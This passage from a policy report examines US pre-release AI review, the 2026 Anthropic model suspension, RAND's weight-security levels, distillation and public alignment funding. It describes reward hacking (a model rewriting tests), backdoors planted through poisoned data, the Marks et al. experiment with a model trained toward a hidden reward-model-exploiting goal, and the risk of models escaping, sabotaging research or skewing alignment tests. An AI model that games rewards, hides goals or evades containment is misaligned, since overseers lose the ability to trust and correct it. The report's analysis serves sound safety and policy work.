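Agencies had until 1 August 2026 to design the voluntary framework. A White House official told Semafor that they finished on time (*White House silent on public release of its AI framework*). An official confirmed this to CBS News but gave no details of the contents (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). The White House planned to brief companies on 4 August but did not publish the document. It was still unpublished on 13 October (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

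Even the largest developers seem to have had only partial knowledge of the framework in advance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, according to an Axios report relayed by the Croatian site tportal in *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*. But Semafor's sources said none of the three had seen the details of the finished framework before the briefing. An official told Axios the White House would not necessarily publish something just because it was unclassified.

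There appears to be no public list of the companies that have joined. The White House official said only that the administration was working with many more companies than those three. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-source developers were mostly absent from the preview. A coalition of groups from the left and the right wants the White House to publish the text. The secrecy helps large companies because a developer that has read the rules can plan a release around them, while a smaller one has to decide whether to join without knowing the terms.

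Since then the administration has put more emphasis on companies checking themselves. On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed a one-page accord that commits the companies to internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Five days later Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, with a report due 120 days later, around the start of February 2027.

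The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by the end of 2026 and to have minimum internal controls in place a month later, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Auditors can check whether a company follows its own rules, but they would be a poor substitute for government testers where the right answers are classified. Neither commitment gives the government access to models before release.

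### What the critics would change

The Federation of American Scientists wants federally funded research centres to check the evaluations because the NSA's director both sets the standard and applies it. Centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory don't depend on AI developers for money, because their agreements with the government restrict outside work. The federation accepts that an extra assessor would add time and cost.

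The assessors would be independent of the companies but not of the government. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose them, and the federation notes that the centres already work with the agencies in charge of the tests. The assessors would probably catch technical errors but would be less likely to resist a political decision by an agency that pays for their other work.

The federation also proposes that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners based on what each organisation does. A water company could then show that it qualifies, and a rejected applicant could at least point to the criterion it meets. This seems easier to adopt than outside assessment, since a list of eligible functions need not reveal anything about a model's abilities.

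The Congressional Research Service is more concerned that the scheme might miss dangers because a major developer could decline to take part, the definition of a covered model could be too narrow, or the review could be too short. The order also relies on existing budgets, and the Treasury had not specifically requested fiscal 2027 money for the clearinghouse. Companies that take part may face more probing questions about their training data, their models' design and the results of their own tests.

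In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, policy consultant Michelle De Mooy (2026) accepts that reviewing models before release is reasonable but wants developers to be able to predict when it applies. De Mooy explains that export rules have long used published thresholds, such as the key length of encryption software, while the government kept its assessment methods secret. A similar rule for AI could use the amount of training computation. A draft federal bill would set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the figure in the European Union's AI Act.

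A developer knows roughly how much computation a model's training will use before it starts, but that amount is only a rough guide to how dangerous the model will be. Further training can give a model new abilities with little extra computation, and better algorithms let developers do more with the same amount. De Mooy would therefore use a public computation threshold to decide which models need a closer look, and then test what those models can do.

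She also wants a maximum review period, after which the developer may release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power and explains why. The order's "up to thirty days" doesn't specify when the period starts, what would justify an extension or what happens when it ends. These details may matter more to a developer than whether the limit is 30 or 90 days.

### The June 2026 suspension

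On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals inside and outside the United States from accessing Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It used export controls rather than the order. Fable 5 was the public version of Mythos 5, with extra safeguards. The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company shut off both models for every customer to comply. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

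The warning had come from Amazon, Gold (2026) reported for CNN in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*. Amazon had found what the government described as a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards that would give users the abilities of Mythos. Anthropic replied that the jailbreaks were simple and that other public models had similar weaknesses.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, reportedly about 100. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable, which had been in place for 18 days, and Anthropic planned to start restoring access the next day. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had told Anthropic in a letter that he was lifting the ban on Fable because the company had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, according to a *Financial Times* report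 cited in Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026).

Lutnick wrote publicly that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". The order's ban on licensing didn't prevent this, because the ban limits only what agencies may do under section 3, and Commerce had used export controls instead. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* describes Commerce's action as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

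An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog calls the export regulations a strained fit for securing government access to models before release. The Commerce Department could in principle have put the models on its list of controlled items. But the category for model weights was to come from a Biden-era rule, which Trump's Commerce Department rescinded in May 2025.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* objects that the decision was not based on formal tests or agreed thresholds. It was also hard to tell whether officials were worried about safety or wanted to hurt a company they disliked. The Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February and was trying to label the company a supply-chain risk.

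OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6, but at the government's request it released the model on 26 June only to a small group of partners. It told the government who the partners were and said that it didn't want such a process to become the long-term default. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch.

*What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, argues that the voluntary programme had turned out to be an involuntary system of approval. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, makes the same argument but allows that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate. Conner wrote both the Center for American Progress article and the October one on the unpublished framework, so those two are not independent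 criticisms.

The suspension is an imperfect test of early access because the framework did not exist yet and the warning came from a company, about a model already on sale. But it shows how a government may react to bad news about a model when no rules govern the response. A developer who saw this could reasonably conclude that telling officials about a weakness is dangerous. Testers do their best work when developers give them models without safeguards and answer questions candidly, so a government that punishes disclosure will probably learn less.

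### Early warning and its costs

There is better evidence from Britain than from the United States that early access gives governments useful warning. AISI has no power to block a release, yet OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged flaws that it found. Companies raised both American alarms of 2026, when Anthropic announced what Mythos could do and Amazon reported the problem with Fable. CAISI's tests seem to have had little influence on the suspension.

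A tester with no power to stop a release is easier to trust, but a model may eventually be too dangerous to release, and someone would then need the authority to restrict it. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a congressional override. Giving that power to someone other than the testers would help. Developers would still know that a bad test result could block a launch, but they would also know who decides, on what grounds and how long a restriction could last.

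Favouritism is the hardest risk to detect from outside. As of August, about 100 organisations had access through a process with no published criteria, according to De Mooy. Early access to a strong hacking model helps a bank repair its systems, and may also give it an advantage over rivals that are still waiting. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical administration that gives only one political party's national committee access to a new model before an election. There is no evidence that this has happened, but an unpublished list of organisations with access would make it difficult to rule out.

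The same secrecy would help a faction that wanted to use advanced AI to take power, the danger Cass-Beggs and da Mota describe. Such a group would gain far more from a month of exclusive access to the best model than from a test report. This is a good reason to limit early access to testing and repair, and to require separate permission, with outside oversight, before an agency uses an unreleased model in its own operations.

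Delay does more harm when progress is fast. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that restrictions on releases could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad. GPT-5.6's 12 days in limited release were probably a minor setback, but customers also suffer when they can't tell whether a model will be available next week. Hospitals, banks and universities that had built services on Fable lost it without warning. If progress stalled, few new models would cross the threshold and a month's wait would hardly matter, so access for testing would be a low-regret measure in that future too.

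Leaks would be harmful in almost any future, and the Congressional Research Service warns that federal systems holding sensitive details of models and cyber threats could become a target. How much a thief could take depends on the form of access. If testers send questions to a model on the developer's servers, a break-in at the agency might expose test results and unpatched flaws, but not the model. If the developer gives the agency a copy of the weights, the testers can work more independently, but the government must protect that copy to the same standard as the developer protects the original.

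## Protecting model weights from theft

A government's copy of a model's weights needs strong protection because a thief could use it as well as the original. The weights contain the results of everything that went into training, including computing power, data and years of improvements to the developer's methods. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) cites an estimate of nearly $200 million for training Google's Gemini Ultra. Anyone rebuilding such a model from scratch would have to pay for all of that again. A thief with the weights needs only some chips and the model's architecture (the layout of its calculations), which the weights themselves may reveal.

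### What a thief gets, and what is missing

Running a stolen model on a small scale is cheap. In 2024 RAND put the cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or under $7 for a million words. Newer models often reason at length before they answer, which costs more, but a criminal group could still afford to run one. The group could also remove the safeguards, and the developer could not see how the group used the model.

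A state that stole a model's weights would still need chips to run it. To have hundreds of thousands of copies working on its own AI research, it would need data centres comparable to the developer's. It also wouldn't get the staff who trained the model and know how to improve it. When the developer finished a better version, the state would have to steal that too or fall behind.

Weights are easier to guard than ideas such as algorithms, which an engineer can memorise or pass on in conversation. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, for which the think tank IAPS interviewed or consulted 21 security experts, points out that nobody can do this with the terabytes of numbers that make up a model's weights. Even perfect protection of Google's weights would not have stopped the former employee whom a San Francisco jury convicted in January 2026 of stealing thousands of pages of confidential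 information about the company's AI technology on behalf of China.

### RAND's attack routes and security levels

Most current work on weight security uses the framework in RAND's 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*. The report draws on interviews with 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry, and lists 38 ways to steal weights. Some are ordinary, such as exploiting outdated software or tricking an employee into giving up a password. A $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a computer. Other methods need a state's resources, such as reconstructing data from the signals that electronic equipment leaks, or having a spy apply for a job. The list also includes armed break-ins and military takeover. RAND found evidence that attackers had used the vast majority of these methods, though mostly against other targets.

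A defence against one method of theft does little against other methods. If a company encrypts its main copy of the weights but leaves a second copy on a poorly protected server, a thief will take the second copy. RAND therefore defined each security level by the attackers a whole system should be able to stop, and listed dozens of safeguards for reaching it. The table gives one safeguard for each level.

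| Level | Attackers the system should stop | One safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted attacks on many systems at once | Staff need a second proof of identity besides a password |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights stay on servers and never on laptops |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees | Staff use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult |
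| SL4 | Routine operations by the leading state hackers | Hardware limits how fast data can leave the system |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Except when serving users, weights sit on a network with no outside connection |

The SL4 limit on outgoing data relies on the large size of model weights. A one-terabyte model could be copied out over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in about 13 minutes. If the hardware limited outgoing data to one megabyte per second, the theft would take more than 11 days, giving guards time to notice. That rate would still allow more than 150,000 words of ordinary output per second. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits were extremely useful and nearly free, while others thought they wouldn't work and would badly hamper legitimate users.

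For the higher levels, RAND also assumes that some defences will fail, so it asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

### Why the highest level may need a government

RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would probably take help from the national security community. One reason is that companies can hardly prepare for methods they have never heard of. The most capable states use methods years ahead of published research, and many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of such attacks they knew of had never become public. An intelligence agency that uses similar methods abroad has a much better idea of what to look for than a company does.

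Companies also lack the powers to investigate their own staff thoroughly. For example, they can't check applicants against intelligence files. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) plan for an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts with several years and up to $1 billion, who could easily afford to bribe an engineer. Their draft standard has companies interview the most trusted employees and their referees, and forbids anyone to be alone in the most sensitive areas. They describe this as the strongest private approximation to a government clearance, and leave open whether it is enough.

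It is less clear that government help would be enough. Some of RAND's experts thought SL3 measures would protect against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Public spending on SL5 would be unnecessary if SL3 measures are enough, and largely wasted if no system can seriously hinder those states. The experts agreed much more about SL1 and SL2, where companies need little government help.

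### Progress since 2024

The best public estimate of the laboratories' security levels in 2025 is an informal one, from the talk *Security* that May by a co-leader of the SL5 Task Force, the nonprofit group behind the draft standard. The speaker said that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, and that a few might have started on SL4. Outsiders could not check this because the companies had not published their levels, but it is consistent with IFP's finding no training centre at SL4 that year.

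Several incidents in 2026 suggest that even SL3 was incomplete at some companies. In July, three researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and reached the repository that holds most of OpenAI's code, according to *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, a Reuters story in The Indian Express. In October, prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. Later that month, the start-up Cathedral Systems said it had hacked into Anthropic and reached Slack channels where employees discussed sensitive details of models.

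Reuters does not report that anyone took weights in these cases, and OpenAI says it keeps its weights outside the repository. But three researchers with a commercial AI model are much weaker than the attackers SL4 is meant to stop. OpenAI has since increased its security efforts. One of Reuters' sources said that in August it moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". IFP similarly argues that the market won't protect the models.

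#### Work on SL5

The draft standard shows how SL5 would constrain a laboratory. The weights would sit in enclaves, which are isolated rooms or buildings within a network that has no outside connection. Every program would need testing and a cryptographic signature before it could run there. Large transfers would have to travel on encrypted drives because the enclave's connection would be too slow. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this could make training one model across several sites infeasible, and they ask for ideas to avoid the problem. Chips are another obstacle. The security features of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for instance, aren't designed to withstand physical attack, and new hardware features take years to develop.

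The Task Force doesn't expect laboratories to work this way now, but it wants them to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore concentrates on buildings, chips and other things that companies have to order years ahead. Sella Nevo, who led the 2024 report, has proposed a faster national effort in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, written for IFP.

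RAND has also become more optimistic. Its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that proven technology is already good enough to build an SL5 data centre. The proposed centres would only run finished models, which is much easier to secure than training new ones. Their software would be fixed, few people could enter, and devices called data diodes would let information flow in only one direction. RAND recommends such centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and accepts that the restrictions rule out many other uses. An intelligence agency might tolerate restrictions that a company with millions of customers could not. RAND is still asking for detailed designs and prototypes, so nobody has tested the claim against a real attacker.

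Official standards are at an earlier stage. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a draft published in July, examines threats to AI data centres and offers basic recommendations. For a workshop that month, NIST (2026) scheduled talks on the SL5 draft, a RAND standard for SL3 and a CAISI framework for data centres. A company that wants to show customers or officials how secure it is will need a more settled standard.

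#### What NSPM-11 adds

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, told national security agencies to give their staff the most advanced models. It also gave officials 90 days, until 3 September, to plan how those agencies will get enough computing power. The plan should include new AI computing facilities with "appropriate high security requirements", if Congress provides the money. The memorandum doesn't specify a security level, and these facilities would protect the government's own work rather than the laboratories'.

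The other provision directed the defence and energy departments, the NSA and the director of national intelligence to form partnerships with "willing" companies by 3 October. Agencies may share intelligence about threats, attack a company's systems with its permission to find weaknesses, and help to secure its data centres. They may also help with personnel vetting, which addresses the gap that Thiergart and colleagues identified. But companies can decline, and those most worried about falling behind have the strongest reason to avoid extra checks.

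### Distillation

A rival can get some of a model's abilities without access to its weights. In distillation, a developer sends a better model many questions, often through ordinary customer accounts, and trains its own model to give similar answers. The result is only an imitation, likely to be weakest on subjects the questions didn't cover. The rival also needs chips and engineers to train its model, whereas a thief who has the weights can skip that training.

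RAND included distillation among its 38 attack routes. In April 2026 the White House accused China of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). Under NSPM-11, the new partnerships are to guard against distillation. Companies defend against it mostly by limiting use. They can cap the number of questions from each account and block suspicious patterns, but a rival can open thousands of accounts and make each look like an ordinary customer.

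Companies can also make a model's outputs less useful to imitators. Developers often hide a model's written reasoning, which is especially good training material because it includes the steps as well as the answer, but this can fail too. Townsend (2026), in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*, reports that the security company Xint found a flaw in OpenAI's compaction process, which condenses long sessions. The flaw let researchers move reasoning between models and might have made distillation cheaper.

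An air gap would stop outsiders from distilling a model, but only if the developer doesn't sell it. Once customers can use a model, rivals can get its answers too, no matter how carefully the company guards the weights.

### What protection buys

The value of stopping theft depends on what a thief could have downloaded for free. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that since January the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, had been on average four months behind the best closed ones. At that pace, a thief who copied a closed model on the day of its release would have it about four months before an open model of equal ability appeared. A theft three months after release would gain only about one month, and a theft five months after release would gain nothing.

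| Lead of closed models | Gain from theft on release day | Gain from theft three months later | Gain from theft six months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months (Epoch AI's average) | 4 months | 1 month | None |
| 7 months | 7 months | 4 months | 1 month |
| 12 months | 12 months | 9 months | 6 months |

A larger lead makes each theft more valuable and keeps theft worthwhile for longer. If the lead grew from four months to twelve, stealing a model three months after it was developed would save the thief nine months instead of one. The difference in ability would also be greater. At the pace AISI estimated in February 2026, the length of cyber tasks the best models can complete grows about 1.8 times in four months and almost six times in twelve.

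Four months may be an underestimate, particularly for dangerous abilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber abilities at six to seven months in October 2026. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the general gap is almost twice as large as public benchmarks indicate. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, warns that such comparisons test models in simple set-ups, without the coding tools that developers train them to use.

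The calculation also leaves out some benefits of security. A developer may use a model internally for months before releasing it, and a thief who takes it during that time gains those months too. A rival that can steal every new model stays level with the leader, so good security keeps that rival about four months behind for as long as the security holds. If the armed forces rely on a model, an enemy with the weights could search for inputs that mislead it, which would be useful for as long as the model remained in service, even if better ones were free.

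Closed models' lead over open-weight models depends partly on distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. If open-weight developers are doing this, blocking it would lengthen the lead and make the closed models' weights more worth guarding. A government that pays for SL5 security but ignores distillation may be protecting a lead that is shrinking even without theft.

### Where the measure works and where it doesn't

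Weight security is most valuable in a close rivalry between states, especially if AI begins to automate AI research. A stolen model could then help build its successors, and the thief's gain could last much longer than four months. But security that also prevented sabotage would undermine the deterrence proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy*.

If powerful models spread quickly, there is less to protect. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains that criminals can already remove the safeguards from open-weight models and run them on their own machines. In July more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit such models, partly because defenders need them too. If powerful models were widespread, a government would do more good by helping hospitals and utilities repair their systems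 than by heavily securing a laboratory. A long stall in AI progress would also leave less to protect, because open models would have time to catch up.

Security up to about SL3 is a low-regret measure, since it also protects customers' data and unpublished research. The case for SL5 depends more on there being rivalry and a large lead. The Task Force's plan limits what laboratories would lose if those conditions don't hold, because they would prepare early but put off the most disruptive restrictions until they need them. But the plan allows six months to put those restrictions in place, and Epoch AI puts open models only four months behind. A laboratory that waited until it had a model worth stealing might finish the work after an open model had caught up. Secrecy also has a drawback in every scenario, because rules that keep spies away from a model can also keep out independent researchers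 who might notice that it is unsafe.

The case for SL5 is stronger if a model might try to escape. Slow connections and strict limits on code make it harder for either a spy or the model itself to copy the weights out. Thiergart and colleagues note this overlap, but their first draft has no measures designed specifically for misaligned AI. A model inside the enclave could still sabotage the research it was helping with, even if the perimeter were secure.

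## Public funding for alignment and interpretability research

A secure data centre can contain a model, but changing what the model does with the access it already has requires alignment research, including interpretability. Several governments now fund this research, though for different reasons and so far with fairly small sums.

### What the money would buy

The most detailed American list of research problems is *AI Forge* (2026), a guide for universities that covers 15 of them. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research, developed it with the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The guide draws on a January 2026 workshop with eight frontier AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies.

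Five of the problems concern interpretability. Many current methods show only that a feature mattered to a model's decision. DARPA wants methods that establish what caused the decision and predict how the same mechanism will behave under stress. It also wants tools for tracing failures that build up over many steps. For example, an agent might delete the wrong files on Friday because of a document it read on Monday, and someone checking only its last few actions would miss the cause.

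Research on control deals with two ways training can go wrong. In goal misspecification, developers reward something other than what they intended. For instance, a model rewarded for passing software tests may learn to rewrite the tests. In goal misgeneralisation, a model behaves well in training but goes badly wrong in a new situation. DARPA would pay for models that recognise the limits of their competence and request help, sandboxes built on the assumption that the agent inside can't be trusted, and controls that can take away an agent's tools while it is working.

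The other five problems concern deliberate attacks. A tiny number of manipulated files in the training data can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in particular circumstances. Nobody can check every file in a dataset the size of the internet, so DARPA wants tests that reveal a backdoor's effects even when the manipulated files can't be found.

A 2025 experiment shows how researchers might find a language model's hidden goal. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues deliberately gave a model such a goal. They first taught it about supposed flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One supposed flaw was giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of the flaws, and it began to exploit others that it had been taught about but not trained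 to exploit. It had developed a general aim of getting high scores from reward models, whether or not that helped the user.

Four teams who knew none of this then looked for problems with the model, and three found the hidden goal. One of their tools was a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many features, some of which correspond to recognisable subjects. If a feature associated with reward models is active while the model writes a recipe, investigators have a good clue about why the recipe contains chocolate. The successful teams could also study the training data. The fourth team could only send the model prompts, and it did not find the hidden goal.

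This test was fairly easy because the researchers had planted the goal and the training data described it in plain English. A goal that arose by accident might leave no such description. Government testers who can only question a model on the developer's servers could also fail as the fourth team did.

### One vocabulary for two aims

The AI Action Plan, which AGORA reproduces, called for the DARPA programme in July 2025. It also recommended that the national research strategy prioritise interpretability, control and robustness, and that academics look for weaknesses in AI systems at a hackathon. The plan justifies this research on military grounds, arguing that developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes the model hard to use where lives are at stake. Better research, it argues, would let the United States make fuller use of AI in national security.

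The White House used similar language in NSPM-11 eleven months later. National security agencies must make sure that the AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and they must prioritise research on these qualities. The memorandum defines all four:

- Reliability is the ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions.
- Robustness is the ability to keep up performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside the intended operating conditions.
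- Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues a given set of objectives.
- Controllability is the ability to monitor a system and correct it when necessary.

An officer buying software for drones would treat alignment as a product specification. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* also treats it this way, as a requirement that systems be steerable to the commander's intent and controllable when they drift. The White House's *Fact Sheet* on the memorandum also concerns systems already in the field, which soldiers need to rely on.

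People who worry about loss of control want more than reliability as the memorandum defines it. A model with a hidden goal could meet that definition even if it performed without failure for years under given conditions and then became dangerous when the conditions changed.

Much of this research serves both military and safety aims. A model with an enemy's backdoor and a model with a goal that arose by accident both behave well until something triggers them, so a method that detects one problem may well detect the other. Armed forces and safety researchers also both need sandboxes that a model can't escape and tests that it can't recognise as tests. DARPA wants its control research to produce dependable behaviour now and to prepare for human control of more capable systems later.

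Some of the research matters more to one group than to others. Armed forces have the most to gain from stopping an agent from leaking data between classification levels, or from keeping a group of agents working after an enemy has subverted one of them. Controlling AI that does its own research matters most to people who fear runaway AI. DARPA included that problem in its second list. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, a page on the programme's site, showed the list in November 2026.

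Guaranteeing the military's access to AI systems conflicts with letting developers shut down unsafe ones. NSPM-11 tells agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable or materially modify an AI system that soldiers depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This is reasonable protection against a supplier withdrawing its product during a war. But a developer that discovers a hidden goal in its model may need to shut the model down within hours, and such a contract would require it to get the government's approval first.

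### Sums announced, awarded and spent

Neither the Action Plan's passage on this research nor NSPM-11 specifies an amount, and part of the work under the memorandum depends on money from Congress. DARPA's programme page, *AI Forge*, gives no total budget either. The best indication of scale is *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a letter from the programme manager, Matthew Marge, which describes university projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more, each lasting up to a year. DARPA expects to make "several" awards annually. Ten projects at $3 million each would cost $30 million a year. By comparison, DARPA has spent more than $2 billion on AI since 2018, according to its *Reimagining the future of artificial intelligence for national security*.

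In late August 2026, GovSignals' *About AI Forge* listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published results. Three months later, the site still gave 23 October as the date of the next schedule, which could mean that the schedule was delayed or just that nobody had updated the page.

Britain has moved faster, launching an international fund of over £15 million in July 2025, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025). The fund had reached £27 million by February 2026, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The first 60 grants went to projects in eight countries. The institute offers up to £1 million per project, and the average grant is about £450,000.

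In September 2026, Canada and Germany promised 300 million Canadian dollars to LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that LawZero is building "Scientist AI", a system to monitor AI agents and limit what they do. The commitment is much larger than the British fund, which supports dozens of ideas, but it goes mainly to one approach at one organisation.

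| Programme | Announced or requested | Appropriated, awarded or spent |
|---|---|---|
| AI Forge (United States) | Several projects a year, at $750,000 to $3 million or more each | No active projects in late August 2026 |
| NSPM-11 research priority (United States) | No sum | No separate appropriation named |
| Alignment Project (Britain and partners) | Over £15 million in July 2025, £27 million by February 2026 | Over £27 million awarded in the first round |
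| LawZero (Canada and Germany) | 300 million Canadian dollars in September 2026 | No spending reported yet |

Even the British figure measures money promised in awards, not how much researchers have spent. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of it, about a fifth, so the total is not all public money.

Larger figures for AISI can overstate public funding for alignment research, because most of the institute's work is in other areas. Mint's *AI oversight* reports that the institute received £240 million in 2025 and has about £66 million a year. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the government pledged another £120 million in October 2026. It describes the institute as a tester of models and doesn't say how much of the new money will go to research grants.

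AI companies seldom disclose what they spend on alignment, so public funding cannot be compared directly with private funding. Their other spending gives some sense of scale. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned to invest more than £27 million every half hour in 2026.

American public research may also have less money overall. Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, reports that total federal research funding is set to fall in 2027. The White House has also proposed a large cut to NSF, one of the programme's sponsors.

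### The case for funding it in any future

If AI progress stalls, hospitals, banks and armies will still use models that make errors nobody can explain, and researchers will have time to study the models. If progress is fast, alignment and interpretability research might reveal a dangerous goal before a model can act on it. In a contest with China, a country with dependable systems could use them for more tasks. Bullock (2025) wrote in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* that each of the plan's three actions on the subject seemed useful for the security of frontier AI. The research also costs so little that losing all the money would hardly affect a government's budget.

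Interpretability tools depend on the kind of model they examine, so a new technical approach to AI could make many of them obsolete and waste much of the public funding. A sparse autoencoder trained on one model, for example, is of little use for another. Government experts could learn a new architecture, and work on sandboxes and tests would probably stay useful for longer.

Alignment research could do harm if a small group used advanced AI to take power, because a perfectly steerable model pursues whatever objectives its operator gives it. The group would no longer need soldiers or officials who might have refused an illegal order. NSPM-11 requires agencies to respect the law and the Constitution, but a model that meets its definition of steerability would work equally well for an operator who ignores both. Public funding of alignment research is therefore a low-regret measure rather than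 a no-regret one.

#### Does it speed up capabilities?

DARPA funds this research on the hypothesis, stated on its programme page, that it can help industry and federal agencies adopt AI faster. One of the programme's 15 problems is how to secure models that keep learning while in use, and DARPA holds that the military benefits of such models outweigh the risks. A developer could use the results to release continually learning systems sooner. Those systems would be harder to evaluate, because a model might behave differently a few months after passing a test.

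Some safety research, such as work on better sandboxes or tests for backdoors, does little to help developers build stronger models, though it may make them more willing to release such models. Funders could therefore give priority to methods that detect problems over methods that make models more useful.

#### Would companies fund it anyway?

DARPA argues that industry underfunds the research problems on its list because they lack an immediate commercial payoff. This is convincing for classified networks and military certification, but less so for models that follow instructions and resist manipulation, which customers plainly want. In the IAPS response to the Action Plan, Joe O'Brien asked for public money to go especially to research that industry neglects, such as how multiple AI systems interact. DARPA's list does include the security of groups of agents.

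However, frontier companies helped settle that list, and they have little reason to propose research that might embarrass them. Public funders contribute the most when they pay outsiders to examine commercial models and publish what they find. OpenAI's contribution to the British fund suggests at least one company sees value in outside research, but it also makes the fund a little less independent of the companies whose models its researchers may study.

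#### Will the results come too late?

At the launch of the Alignment Project, AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, said that progress on alignment was "not happening fast enough" relative to AI development, DIGIT reported. The British fund made its first grants about seven months after launch. The American programme had no active project 13 months after the Action Plan called for the programme. If a one-year project began in September 2026, the model it studied would probably be several generations old by the time the project finished.

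This objection is strongest if AGI arrives within two or three years. It also supports funding the work quickly, since a government that waits until the danger is obvious will start even later. Grants could at least favour methods that researchers can transfer to new models with little extra work.

### Money, labour and automated research

The American programme has drawn interest from 129 institutions but makes only several awards a year, so it seems to lack money and speed more than willing researchers. But interest is weak evidence of ability, and some of these universities may have nobody who has worked on a frontier model. Their researchers also need computing power. DARPA promises access to frontier-scale computing and models, and the Alignment Project offers up to £5 million in cloud credits. LawZero plans to spend part of its new funding on a computing facility in Canada.

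AI agents that can carry out research would make it less limited by human labour, so a funder could buy experiments by paying for computing time, and a small team could try hundreds of ideas. Someone would still have to decide which results are true. DARPA warns that evaluation becomes exceptionally difficult once models surpass human experts, particularly on questions with no agreed answer. It also warns that automated explanations of a model's behaviour can be fluent but wrong.

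Alignment research is also awkward to hand over to AI because a model with a hidden goal may have a reason to design a bad test for hidden goals. Automation would therefore make people who can check such work more valuable, and a programme that spent its whole budget on computing would soon run short of them. Public money is probably better spent on training and paying these people now, while the results are still simple enough to learn on.

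### How often the reports recommend it

Only two of the six texts compared earlier recommend public funding for alignment and interpretability research, making it and weight security the least common recommendations. Of the two, only IFP's proposal is specific.

Support for this research also appears under other names. Before the Action Plan was published, a proposal from the Federation of American Scientists recommended making "AI assurance and security" a research priority in the plan and in the national research strategy, and suggested a role for DARPA. The plan adopted much the same arrangement. Counting such proposals makes funding for alignment and interpretability look more popular, but assurance research can mean testing whether a targeting system works in fog, which would do little to reveal whether an AI system has a hidden goal.

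## Testing the measures against several futures

Like alignment research, the other five measures help in some futures and do harm in others. Reports that call a measure robust usually weigh these futures against each other in words, if at all. Decision theorists make the comparison numerically, and one of their methods doesn't require predicting which future will occur.

### How to calculate regret

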